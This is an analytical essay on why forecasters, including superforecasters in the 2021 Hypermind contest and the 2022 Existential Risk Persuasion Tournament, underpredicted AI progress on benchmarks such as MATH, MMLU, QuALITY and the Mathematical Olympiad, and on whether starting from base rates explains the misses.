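# Underprediction of AI benchmark progress by forecasters who start from base rates

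## Base rates, AI benchmarks and the argument to be tested

People who forecast AI progress often predict how well AI systems will score by a given date on a benchmark, which is a fixed test. Each system gets a numerical score, so anyone can check the forecast afterwards. In 2021 and 2022, two research groups asked skilled generalist forecasters for predictions of this kind. AI systems then did far better on tests of mathematics and general knowledge than most of those forecasters had thought likely.

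The best-known case concerns MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. In August 2021 the best AI system could solve 6.9% of them. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind expected the best score to reach 12.7% by the end of June 2022. It reached 50.3%, according to *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) by Jacob Steinhardt, the machine-learning professor who commissioned the forecasts.

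A common explanation for the underprediction is the forecasters' method. Good generalists learn to start with a base rate, which is how often or how fast something has happened in a set of past cases, and then consider what is special about the current case. If progress was slow in the past and is fast now, a forecaster who starts from the past will presumably predict too little. But the method has decent experimental support in other fields, so the explanation needs testing before anyone abandons the method.

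### How a base-rate-first forecast works

Econlib's *Outside First* (2015) quotes an example from the book *Superforecasting* in which someone describes a family called the Renzettis in detail and asks whether they own a pet. Before considering the details, a careful forecaster picks a reference class, the set of cases from which to take the base rate. Here it can be American households. About 62% of them own pets, so the forecaster starts at 62% and then uses the details to adjust the estimate up or down. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls the starting figure the "outside view" and the particulars of the case the "inside view".

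The more telling the details are, the further they should move the estimate, and we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far. Suppose the Renzettis have children and a garden, and this combination is twice as common among households with pets as among those without. The starting odds that they have a pet are 62 to 38, or about 1.6 to 1. Doubling them gives about 3.3 to 1, or a probability of 77%. A forecaster who started from the children and the garden instead of the base rate might well have said 95%.

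A base rate for the Renzettis is easy to find because there are many similar households. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) gives a harder case, the chance that North and South Korea will fight a war within ten years that kills more than a thousand people. The two countries had not fought for about 50 years, so the reviewer starts at no more than about 20% per decade and then adjusts for current events. That figure uses only five decades of one peninsula's history. A forecaster who looked at all hostile neighbours since 1945 could get a different figure, and the method does not specify which reference class to use.

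For a quantity that changes over time, such as a test score, the base rate is a rate of change. The forecaster starts from how many points a year this score, or similar ones, gained in the past.

### The record in geopolitics

The method owes its reputation largely to the Good Judgment Project, a research team that Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led in a forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored the tournament. The questions were political and economic, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before a certain date or whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years. The team scored participants' probabilities with the Brier score, which adds up the squared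 gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. The score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it does not.

After its first year, the Good Judgment Project put the top 2% of its participants, 60 people, into five elite teams. These were the first superforecasters, a term now used for generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Their accuracy did not fall back towards the average in the second year, as it would have if their first-year results had been due to luck. In the first week of a question, their forecasts averaged a Brier score of 0.25, against 0.46 for untrained people working alone. In the last week, the figures were 0.07 and 0.26. The project as a whole beat a control forecast, the simple average of ordinary forecasters,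 by more than 60%, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

None of that isolates the effect of base rates, since superforecasters were also unusually able and worked in teams. The training experiments come closer. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers four years in which the project randomly assigned some forecasters to a tutorial of under an hour and others to no training. The tutorial taught reference classes, which the project called comparison classes, along with averaging, statistical models and common biases. Forecasters who took it scored 10% better than the control group in the first year, and 12%, 6% and 7% better in the next three.

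In the fourth year, trained forecasters could also tick a box to show which of the taught principles they had used in a forecast. Forecasts with the comparison-class box ticked had an average Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.26 for the next-best principles and 0.49 for the control group's explained forecasts. This is the programme's most direct evidence for base rates, but it is a correlation based on self-report. Forecasters may have used comparison classes mainly when a good one was available. In the first year, moreover, a different tutorial, on building scenarios and questioning assumptions, produced a gain of 11%. Mellers and colleagues found the probability tutorial somewhat better than the scenario one, while Chang and colleagues, with a smaller sample, found no difference.

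The people who teach the method tell forecasters to start from the base rate and then adjust. The third of the *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters* (2015), by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, asks for a balance between the outside and inside views. Their example is the economist Larry Summers, who reportedly doubled any time estimate from an employee and then moved it to the next larger unit, so that one hour became two days. Tetlock and Gardner add that Summers would revise this correction for an employee who kept delivering on time. Their fourth commandment says that superforecasters mostly update in small steps but can also make large updates when the evidence is strong. The Econlib post takes a purer view, arguing that most people would forecast better on base rates alone, without the news, though it accepts that superforecasters must adjust.

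AI Impacts points out that the tournament's results may not extend to technological progress, because its questions mainly concerned geopolitics and looked a few years ahead at most. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) raised a related concern in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommending that forecasters of extreme risks first practise, in simulated worlds, telling stable systems from ones with self-reinforcing loops "that could slip out of control, fast".

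### The four tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Forecasting questions usually concern the state-of-the-art score, which is the best result any AI system has achieved by a given date. This score cannot fall because it is a maximum, and a single new system can raise it suddenly by a large amount.

MATH holds 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty. A system has to produce the final answer itself, and only an exact match counts, so guessing earns almost nothing. When Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, language models scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Letting the models write out their working before answering made them less accurate. Six university students each tried 20 of the problems, with an hour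 and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues concluded that progress would probably take new algorithms, not just the usual remedy of bigger models. If the trend in accuracy with model size held, a model would need about 10^35 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40%, while GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, had fewer than 10^12.

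MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam with 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets 25%. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) put expert performance at roughly 89.8%, partly by educated guess, and found that online crowd workers got 34.5% and GPT-3 got 43.9%. The best system in the paper was a smaller model called UnifiedQA, at 48.9%, though accounts of the forecasts, such as one on the blog Planned Obsolescence, often take GPT-3's score as the starting point.

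In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) test reading comprehension with multiple-choice questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), more than most models of 2021 could take in at once. The questions come from writers who had read the whole passage. To catch questions that a reader could answer by skimming, they gave other people 45 seconds with each one, and a majority of these people got the answer wrong on half of the questions. The best model at the start scored 55.4% overall, while people with unlimited time scored 93.5%. The model scored 46.7% on the half that most of the skimmers got wrong.

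The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for secondary-school students that was not created as an AI benchmark. Over two days, contestants write full proofs for six problems worth seven points each, and roughly the top twelfth win gold. An AI system either reaches the gold-medal threshold or does not, so forecasters have no starting percentage to extrapolate from and naturally ask in which year a system will reach it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

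### Reading a forecast, and telling a miss from a bias

A figure such as 12.7% is only the median of a forecast. Careful contests ask for a probability distribution over all possible scores. The forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to be above or below the median, and has only a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th percentile. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile should therefore contain the result nine times in ten.

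Suppose a forecast has a median of 30%, a 5th percentile of 20% and a 95th percentile of 45%. If the result is 38%, the forecaster's median was too low, but that alone doesn't show a fault, since half of all results should land above the median. A result of 60% would be stronger evidence of a fault, because the forecaster had considered a result that high very unlikely. It still wouldn't be proof, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster, whose stated probabilities match how often things happen, will see one result in twenty land above the 95th percentile.

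Underprediction here means any result above the forecast median. A single case is weak evidence of bias, but repeated cases or results far into the upper tail are stronger evidence. If forecasts are well calibrated and the questions are independent, four results out of four will fall above the median one time in 16, and two out of two will fall above the 95th percentile one time in 400. AI benchmarks are not independent, though. One much better language model can raise scores on mathematics, general knowledge and reading in the same month, so four misses may be only slightly stronger evidence of bias than one.

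### The argument in five premises

The Planned Obsolescence post documents the surprise but does not attribute it to base rates. One reader, replying to a discussion there of AI spending forecasts, came closer to the usual explanation, writing that expert opinion has a conservatism that "doesn't correctly appreciate (rapid) exponential growth". Moving from that remark to a judgment on the base-rate-first method requires five premises. These can be assessed separately, and much of the disagreement comes from treating them as a single claim. For example, someone can accept that historical rates misled the forecasters in 2021 and still hold that the method was sound and that they applied it badly.

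1. The forecasts were too low by more than chance allows. This needs results deep in the upper tail or a run of misses in the same direction, with due allowance for questions that share a cause.

2. The forecasters anchored on historical rates. They started from how fast scores had risen before, or how often such milestones had arrived, and their final numbers stayed close to that start. Steinhardt lists base rates and reference classes among the techniques that professional forecasters use, along with trend extrapolation and the views of experts, so the method was certainly available to them. The premise says more, namely that it set the numbers.

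3. The anchor caused the error. A forecaster can begin from a base rate and go wrong for some other reason, such as not knowing what AI laboratories were working on, or trusting a paper that expected little from bigger models.

4. No reasonable choice of base rate would have avoided it. The forecaster has to choose a reference class, and for MATH the candidates included the test's own short history and the history of other benchmarks. The premise fails if some class that a sensible person could have picked in 2021 pointed to a much higher score.

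5. The same happens wherever progress accelerates. Acceleration means a rising rate of change, and it depends on the unit. A score that goes from 10% to 20% to 40% in successive years is accelerating in percentage points, but it doubles each year at a perfectly steady pace. A forecaster who extrapolated the points would expect 60% the next year, and one who extrapolated the doubling would expect 80%.

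## The 2021 Hypermind forecasts and their results

Jacob Steinhardt's research group opened its contest on Hypermind in August 2021 and accepted forecasts until the end of September. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, funded the contest. Two of the six questions were about the computing power that countries and organizations would devote to AI. For each of the other four, forecasters predicted the state-of-the-art score on a benchmark on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

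Two of the benchmarks were MATH and MMLU, and the other two test computer vision. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognize what is happening in a video clip. Adversarial CIFAR-10 uses small pictures that have been deliberately altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the system will misidentify them. Its score measures robustness, which Steinhardt counts as a safety property rather than a capability.

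*Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) quotes the rules for the two language tests, MATH and MMLU. A model could write out its working before answering a MATH problem, and its developers could train it on anything except the test set. For MMLU, they could not train it specifically on MMLU data. A laboratory had to report the score in a paper or an official announcement, but it did not have to release the model. Steinhardt ruled on unclear cases for MATH.

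Professional forecasters on platforms like Hypermind usually earn money through a proper scoring rule, a formula like the Brier score that rewards people most, on average, for reporting the probabilities they believe. The prizes totaled $30,000 over the four years, rising from $3,000 for 2022 to $12,000 for 2025. Between 60 and 70 people competed on each benchmark, so the average participant could expect about $80 in total from each one. The 2022 forecasts paid the least, at $500 per benchmark, or about $8 per person, if the organizers divided that year's money equally among the questions.

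Eli Lifland, one of the entrants, complained that a fixed prize pool gave entrants an incentive not to share their reasoning, and that the question pages contained very little discussion. Most entrants left no record of how they reached their forecasts, so the second premise, about anchoring on historical rates, is hard to check.

### Results for June 2022

The crowd's forecasts for the first date and the results were as follows. The 90% interval runs from the crowd's 5th percentile to its 95th.

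| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Difference in points | Position in the forecast distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | Far upper tail, outside the 90% interval |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | Far upper tail, outside the 90% interval |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Towards the upper tail, inside the interval |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Towards the lower tail, inside the interval |

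On MATH, the forecasters expected the best score to rise by 5.8 points, and it rose by 43.4. Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on technical writing, set the record and came out on the day the question resolved. Part of its score came from majority voting, in which the model generates many solutions to each problem and submits the most common answer. A leaderboard dataset by the Hugging Face user nlile, *math benchmark test saturation* (2024), lists Minerva at 33.6% without voting. This is more than two and a half times the forecast score, so the forecast would have been far too low even without voting.

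Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind announced in March 2022, set the new record on MMLU. The forecasters expected a gain of 8.2 points over UnifiedQA's 48.9%, and the actual gain was 18.6. Steinhardt also lists a version of GPT-3 with additional training at 53.9%. The forecasters expected a gain of 3.2 points over that score, and the actual gain was 13.6.

If the crowd had been well calibrated and the questions independent, there would have been about a 1 in 19 chance of two or more of the four results falling outside their 90% intervals. This calculation understates the evidence of miscalibration because it treats a result just outside the interval the same as one far outside it, as the MATH result was. It also overstates the evidence by assuming independence, since the two misses both came from large language models, Minerva and Chinchilla. The results still support the first premise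 for language models, and fairly strongly for MATH.

Forecasters overpredicted the robustness score on adversarial CIFAR-10 by 3.8 points, which accounts of the contest that cover only MATH and MMLU leave out. Someone who projects past rates forward should guess too low where progress speeds up and too high where it slows down. One modest miss inside the 90% interval is not enough to show that this happened here. But that miss and the small error on video recognition are evidence against the idea that these forecasters expected too little of every kind of AI system. Steinhardt found the combination somewhat worrying, since capabilities seemed to be advancing quickly while a safety property advanced slowly.

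### Checks on the crowd

One defence of forecasting in general is that this particular crowd was not very good. As far as Lifland could tell, anyone could enter, although writers often call the entrants superforecasters. Steinhardt later wrote that the forecasters did not seem especially good at AI questions or were not trying hard enough. An expected reward of a few dollars would not have encouraged much research.

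Two other sets of forecasts help show how much of the crowd's error came from poor forecasting and how much from hard questions. Lifland, who had a strong record elsewhere, published his own forecasts in 2021. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* ranks him first of all time on the forecasting platform INFER and gives him an average Brier score of 0.23 on another platform, Good Judgment Open, against 0.301 for the median participant. He predicted slower progress than the Hypermind crowd on every question about the speed of progress. He thought the crowd expected too much progress on MATH in particular by 2025, because the problems looked extremely hard. His forecast for MMLU was also lower than the crowd's, but by a smaller margin.

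He later described his MATH forecast as quite poor. The platform limited how wide a distribution he could enter. He thought this had probably made no difference on MATH but might have pushed the MMLU result outside the interval. Lifland reports in *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020–2022* (2022) that he finished 70th of 146 entrants in the contest's first year. This was slightly above average despite two bad misses, because nearly everyone else had missed too.

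That retrospective also explains what he thinks went wrong. He underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 had drawn attention to language models, and he gave too little weight to how fast scores usually rise on new language benchmarks. His example is SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks on which AI systems passed human performance in about a year and a half. By his own account, he had neglected a base rate that pointed to faster progress. He gave this explanation after the event and may be reading the lesson back into his reasoning, but few entrants gave any explanation.

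The result led him to move his median date for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033. AI systems achieved this in July 2025, about eight years before even his revised date.

The other check came from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters whose team had placed first in INFER's first two seasons. Steinhardt paid them about $2,500, nearly as much as the whole contest's prize money for 2022, to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. He chose them for their record and their interest in AI, and they used software that let them draw any distribution. Minerva scored 50.3% in 2022, which was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. They had therefore given AI systems only about a one-in-four chance of exceeding that score by 2026.

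Samotsvety gave a 25% chance that AI systems would reach 50.3% by 2026, but the systems reached it by June 2022. Because a record score cannot fall, the chance Samotsvety would have given to the earlier date could be no higher than 25%, and was presumably far lower. Their median for 2026 was also below 50.3%, while the poorly paid crowd expected 52% a year sooner. Samotsvety had better pay, better software and a better forecasting record than the crowd, but their forecast was, if anything, more pessimistic about AI progress.

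That makes laziness an unlikely explanation for the MATH result. But Lifland was a member of Samotsvety, so his forecast and the group's are not fully independent. Both also came from similar kinds of forecasters, and neither helps much in determining whether the errors came from their method or from the limits of what anyone could have known.

Experts in machine learning may have done no better in 2021. Steinhardt, who had helped create MATH, thought he would have predicted less progress than the crowd and most of his colleagues would have predicted even less. When his group released the test, at least one person told them it was pointless because AI models were so far from being able to do it. Nobody had registered forecasts, though, so this is an impression. Steinhardt later put less trust in it (*AI forecasting two years in*, 2023), because it came from informal hallway conversations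 and people may think harder when they have to write down a number.

### The second round, for June 2023

The forecasters could revise their June 2023 predictions until 14 August 2022, six weeks after Minerva had shown that their first-year MATH forecast was too low. When Steinhardt checked in July, the median forecast was 64.1% for MATH and 72.5% for MMLU. The results were 69.6% and 86.4%, respectively.

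The MATH result was again above the crowd's median, but this time it was well within the range the crowd had considered likely. Steinhardt thinks the Hypermind forecast was better than his own on this question because it was narrower and still contained the result. The record score came from a version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, that researchers had trained further to write solutions step by step. The same paper described a method of choosing among the model's solutions that added about 10 points. Steinhardt excluded that higher score because the method used training data that the rules did not allow. If the rules had allowed it, the crowd's July median would have been about 15 points too low instead of five or six.

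The forecasters again underpredicted progress on MMLU. They expected a gain of 5 points from Chinchilla's 67.5%, but GPT-4 gained almost 19, far outside their distribution. Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, had both considered a score that high quite possible.

In his July 2022 post, Steinhardt had warned that the crowd's median for a year later was too low, because developers could hope to beat it by combining the strengths of two existing models. Chinchilla held the overall record on MMLU, but on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up 19 of the 57, Minerva scored 75.0% and Chinchilla 54.9%. A model as good as Minerva on those 19 and as good as Chinchilla on the rest would gain a third of the difference, or 6.7 points, and score 74.2% overall.

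The forecasters had about a month to act on this and did not do so adequately, which counts against them. But no laboratory was certain to build such a model, and following the argument would have raised their forecast only from 72.5% to 74.2%, a small part of their 14-point error. The rest came from GPT-4 itself, which some people already knew about. One contestant wrote afterwards that they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Forecasters outside OpenAI and its testers had to guess how good the next model would be.

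The same participant also suggested that the crowd's median might still have included forecasts from 2021 that people had never updated. If so, those forecasts caused part of the error by lowering the median below what attentive forecasters believed in the summer of 2022.

### The forecast for 2025

In 2021 the crowd's median forecast for MATH was 21% for June 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, with a range of roughly 40% to 60% for 2025. Steinhardt had expected the test to remain hard for some time, and he was not sure that even the top of his own range for 2025 would have included 50%. Continuing the crowd's trend gave about 80% by 2028, which, he wrote, "still just seems wild to me", but he assumed that the forecasters were right and he was wrong.

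The crowd expected progress to accelerate in percentage points, with gains of about 6, 8, 10 and 21 points over the four periods. But it expected most of the improvement to come near the end, and much of it came in the first year. Minerva almost reached the forecast for 2025 three years early, and the 69.6% score in June 2023 was more than three times the crowd's forecast for that date.

The state-of-the-art MATH score in June 2025 is hard to determine. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) asked for the score on the same dates as the Hypermind contest. After the question closed on 29 June 2025, Metaculus listed it as waiting for a resolution. One difficulty is that AI developers had begun to report results on a smaller test. According to the notes to *simple-evals*, OpenAI's collection of testing code, the company has used MATH-500 for every model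 since o1, which came out in 2024.

MATH-500 is a representative sample of 500 problems from the 5,000 in the full MATH test, covering all five levels of difficulty. People sometimes describe it as a selection of the hardest problems, probably confusing it with Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5*, which consists of the 1,324 test problems at the top level. A model's score on MATH-500 should be about the same as its score on the full test, whereas a high score on only the hardest problems would imply a still higher score on the full test. For a model that can solve 98% of the full test, the sampling error on MATH-500 is usually no more than 1.2 points either way.

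The best models were close to the maximum score on MATH-500 by June 2025. OpenAI lists o3-mini at 97.9% on its highest effort setting, and CodeSOTA's *Math benchmarks*, a page that collects published results, lists o3 at 98.1% and o4-mini at 98.2%. OpenAI had released all three models by April 2025. If MATH-500 is representative of the full test, they would have scored between 97% and 99% on it.

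Direct evidence about the full test is older, and the scores are lower. The top entry in nlile's leaderboard, which runs to the end of 2024, is an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 89.7%. The Metaculus question by Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, resolved at 94.8% for 1 January 2025, but that figure may also be a MATH-500 score, because OpenAI switched to the smaller test.

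By August 2023, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code had reached 84.3% on MATH. One of the people who had collected the human results for MATH objected to counting that score, because the human contestants had no calculators and a short program can find some answers by trying every possibility. Without code, the best entry from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math family in nlile's list still scored 85.9%.

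It is harder to rule out that the models were trained on the answers. Vals AI, which tests models independently, points out that the problems have been public for years and may have been in the training data. The contest's rules excluded models trained on the test set, but a developer who trains on much of the internet can include test problems by accident. Some of the rise since 2021 may therefore reflect memorization rather than mathematical ability. Memorization would have to account for a very large share of the rise for the forecast to have been accurate, because even the 2024 score of 89.7% is almost 38 points above the crowd's median for 2025 and about 30 points above the top of its range.

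## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its results

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It is better evidence than the Hypermind contest in two respects. The organizers recruited superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, whereas anyone could enter the Hypermind contest. They also asked participants to write down their reasons, while few Hypermind entrants explained their forecasts. Of the 169 XPT participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, although Hadshar (2023) reverses these figures in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

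The tournament was mainly about the chance of a global catastrophe or human extinction by 2100. It also included dozens of questions about the near future, partly so that the organizers could later see whether people who forecast the next few years well had particular long-run views. Some of these questions were about MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### How the tournament worked

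Participants first made forecasts alone. The organizers then put them in online groups made up of only superforecasters or only experts, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). After those groups had debated, the organizers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group. The members of the merged groups debated again and submitted new forecasts.

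The tournament had 59 questions, but the Institute's later accuracy report gives the total as 172. The larger number probably comes from counting each date as a separate question. For example, one item on AI spending, quoted in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, covers 2024, 2030 and 2050.

Because forecasters in 2022 could not be paid for being right about 2100, the organizers used reciprocal scoring for long-run questions, which rewards participants for predicting what other participants will forecast. They also gave prizes for good written rationales, and each team summarized its members' main arguments. As a result, much more is known about how these forecasters reasoned than about how the Hypermind crowd did.

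Participants put in uneven amounts of effort. The organizers asked them to concentrate on at least 15 questions each, and one person remembered spending about 90 minutes on a single opening forecast about pandemics. Another reported that only a third of their group joined the discussion, and believed the organizers had wrongly counted them as a superforecaster. These recollections come from only a few people, and a handful of careless answers would not change a group's median much. Still, these accounts are a reason not to treat the forecasts as the best that superforecasters could have produced.

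### The AI forecasts

Forecasters predicted what the state-of-the-art scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY would be in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gives that date for the tournament's short-run forecasts. Accounts that give 2025 probably use the date of the accuracy report by mistake. That report covers questions that resolved by mid-2025. For the Olympiad question, forecasters predicted a year instead of a score.

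Participants could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Minerva and Chinchilla records were public by then, so the forecasters knew about the jump that had surprised the Hypermind crowd. They were predicting what would happen over roughly the next two years.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes. "Domain experts" here means only the tournament's AI experts, not its specialists in other subjects.

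| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached in 2024 | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score reached in 2024 | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score reached in 2024 | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| IMO gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The median superforecaster expected an AI to win a gold medal at the Olympiad in 2035, and the median domain expert expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025.

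For test scores, a percentage in the table, such as 9.3%, is probably the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one. It has to refer to a range of scores because the chance of any exact score is close to zero. For the Olympiad, the percentage is the chance of a gold medal by 2025.

The MATH forecasts fit this reading. The domain experts' median forecast for 2024 was 80%, and their 95th percentile was 95%. A normal distribution fitted to those two points gives a 21.4% chance of a score above about 87%. The leading models of late 2024 scored between about 86% and 90% on the full test.

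A result exactly at the group's median would get 50% on this measure. All eight figures are lower, so both groups underpredicted AI progress on all four questions, though by very different amounts. On QuALITY, the domain experts gave a 43.5% chance to a score at least as high as the actual one, so their median was nearly right. The superforecasters' worst result was on the Olympiad, where the gold medal came earlier than even the optimistic end of their forecast.

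Only that Olympiad result fell outside a 90% interval, and only for the superforecasters. The results on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY were below both groups' 95th percentiles. Both groups did much better than the Hypermind crowd did in June 2022. The XPT forecasters had the advantage of knowing about Minerva, but they also had to forecast further ahead.

The measure has a serious limitation because it favours anyone who expected high scores. Someone certain that AI systems would get every question right on every test would have given a 100% chance to a score at least as high as the actual one, and would have appeared to be the best forecaster. The table shows how surprised each group should have been by the speed of progress, but comparing their accuracy requires a scoring rule that also penalizes forecasts for being too high.

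### How strong the evidence is

How much the four results together count against each group depends on how far they had a common cause.

Suppose first that they were independent. The chance of all four is then the product of the four probabilities:

- Superforecasters: 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.000031, or about 1 in 32,000.
- Domain experts: 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 ≈ 0.0020, or about 1 in 500.

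The domain experts gave the actual results a joint probability about 65 times as large as the superforecasters did. Someone who found the two groups' forecasts equally credible in 2022 would, after updating on the results, favour the experts' forecasts by odds of about 65 to 1. The calculation is rough, partly because it uses a measure that favours high forecasts.

A figure like 1 in 32,000 also makes the superforecasters look worse than they were, because multiplying four probabilities always gives a small number. Even a group whose median was exactly right on all four questions would get 1 in 16. Fisher's method accounts for this by calculating how often a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get a product at least as small by chance. This would happen about 0.8% of the time for the superforecasters' product and about 13% of the time for the experts'. Even if the questions were independent,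 the results would be strong evidence that the superforecasters' expectations were too low but only weak evidence that the experts' were.

Suppose that one cause, such as the general quality of language models, determined all four results. If AI had advanced fast enough for a gold medal by 2025, it would then also have advanced fast enough for the three high test scores. The chance of all four outcomes would be the chance of the least likely one, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the domain experts. The ratio between the two groups' probabilities would fall from 65 to less than 4. A 2.3% outcome is still surprising, but skilled forecasters who answer many questions will see some outcomes that unlikely.

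Neither assumption is realistic. The results shared causes, as the 2023 records on MATH and MMLU had when both came from GPT-4. But each test also required different skills, such as reading long passages for QuALITY and writing complete proofs for the Olympiad. The Olympiad forecast also covered an additional year, in which developers could find new methods too late to affect the 2024 scores.

As an intermediate case, suppose that progress in mathematical reasoning determined the results on MATH and the Olympiad, that progress in knowledge and reading determined those on MMLU and QuALITY, and that the two kinds of progress were unrelated. Multiplying the probabilities of the less likely outcome in each pair gives a joint probability of about 1 in 600 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 47 for the domain experts, a ratio of about 13. The pairing is only illustrative, and the two kinds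 of progress were surely related, which would bring the ratio closer to 4.

The XPT results are therefore moderately strong evidence that superforecasters' predictions were too low by more than chance would explain, which is the first premise of the case against base rates. The evidence is stronger when combined with the Hypermind results, though the same advances in language models contributed to both sets of results.

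### What the comparison with experts can show

The domain experts gave a higher probability than the superforecasters to all four outcomes. On other questions, they also expected faster progress. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that the AI experts generally expected systems to reach capability benchmarks somewhat sooner than the other participants did. One question asked when a single system would be able to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human, and meet three other criteria. The domain experts' median was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060.

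However, few AI experts answered each question. At least 23 took part in the tournament, judging by the number who responded to a survey afterwards. But Hadshar lists only nine AI experts for the question about the Turing test and five for another about general AI, compared with 27 to 34 superforecasters. If the benchmark questions had similar numbers, one or two experts answering differently could have changed the result noticeably.

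A median of so few people is an imprecise estimate of the median for AI experts in general. If nine experts were a random sample, the range from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest would have a 96% chance of containing the median of all AI experts. With five, even the range from the lowest answer to the highest would miss it one time in 16. It is therefore risky to assume that another panel of AI experts would have done as well, although the small sample does not make these experts' forecasts for the four questions any less accurate.

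The participants were not a random sample either. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out. About 42% of all the experts, and 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about powerful AI is common. People who take that possibility seriously may also expect faster progress on benchmarks. That expectation would have made their forecasts more accurate in a period when AI advanced quickly, even if they had no special insight into the tests.

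Inside knowledge could also have helped some experts, though there is no evidence that it did. The Hypermind contestant who knew GPT-4's score early also took part in the XPT, but skipped the MMLU question in both.

The experts had months during the tournament to share whatever public knowledge they had, but this seems to have achieved little. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Participants gave some practical reasons. They communicated through comment threads, often with anonymous teammates, and could wait more than a week for a reply. One superforecaster thought that the organizers had spread the debate over too many questions and that it had mostly stopped being productive after a couple of weeks.

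The superforecasters' estimates of when a system could pass the Turing test converged (their standard deviation fell by 38%), while the AI experts' estimates diverged (their standard deviation rose by 35%). The superforecasters' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they had discussed the question together, so their final answers were not independent.

The AI experts also guessed too low on all four questions, though they had not made their names by starting from base rates. This counts against the idea that the base-rate-first method was the only reason for low forecasts. The experts may have relied on past rates of progress without being taught to, or had other reasons for caution. Either way, their errors suggest that part of the surprise came from the events themselves rather than from the habits of superforecasters.

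### Accuracy on all 38 questions

The four results above come from a set of 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the participants on all 38. The subjects included AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

Across the whole set of questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

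The AI experts' advantage on the benchmarks did not extend to experts in general. On climate technology, for instance, experts and superforecasters both expected too much progress, and the experts' medians were further from the truth. These were different experts, so their errors are not evidence about the AI experts' competence. But experts in both fields expected more progress than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Always trusting the experts would not have improved the forecasts overall.

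The Institute also compared the participants with two simple mechanical methods that forecast from the past without adjusting for what is special about the case. A no-change forecast assumes that the present value will persist, and trend extrapolation assumes that the recent rate of change will continue. Individual participants did not beat either method, despite their expertise, research and months of discussion.

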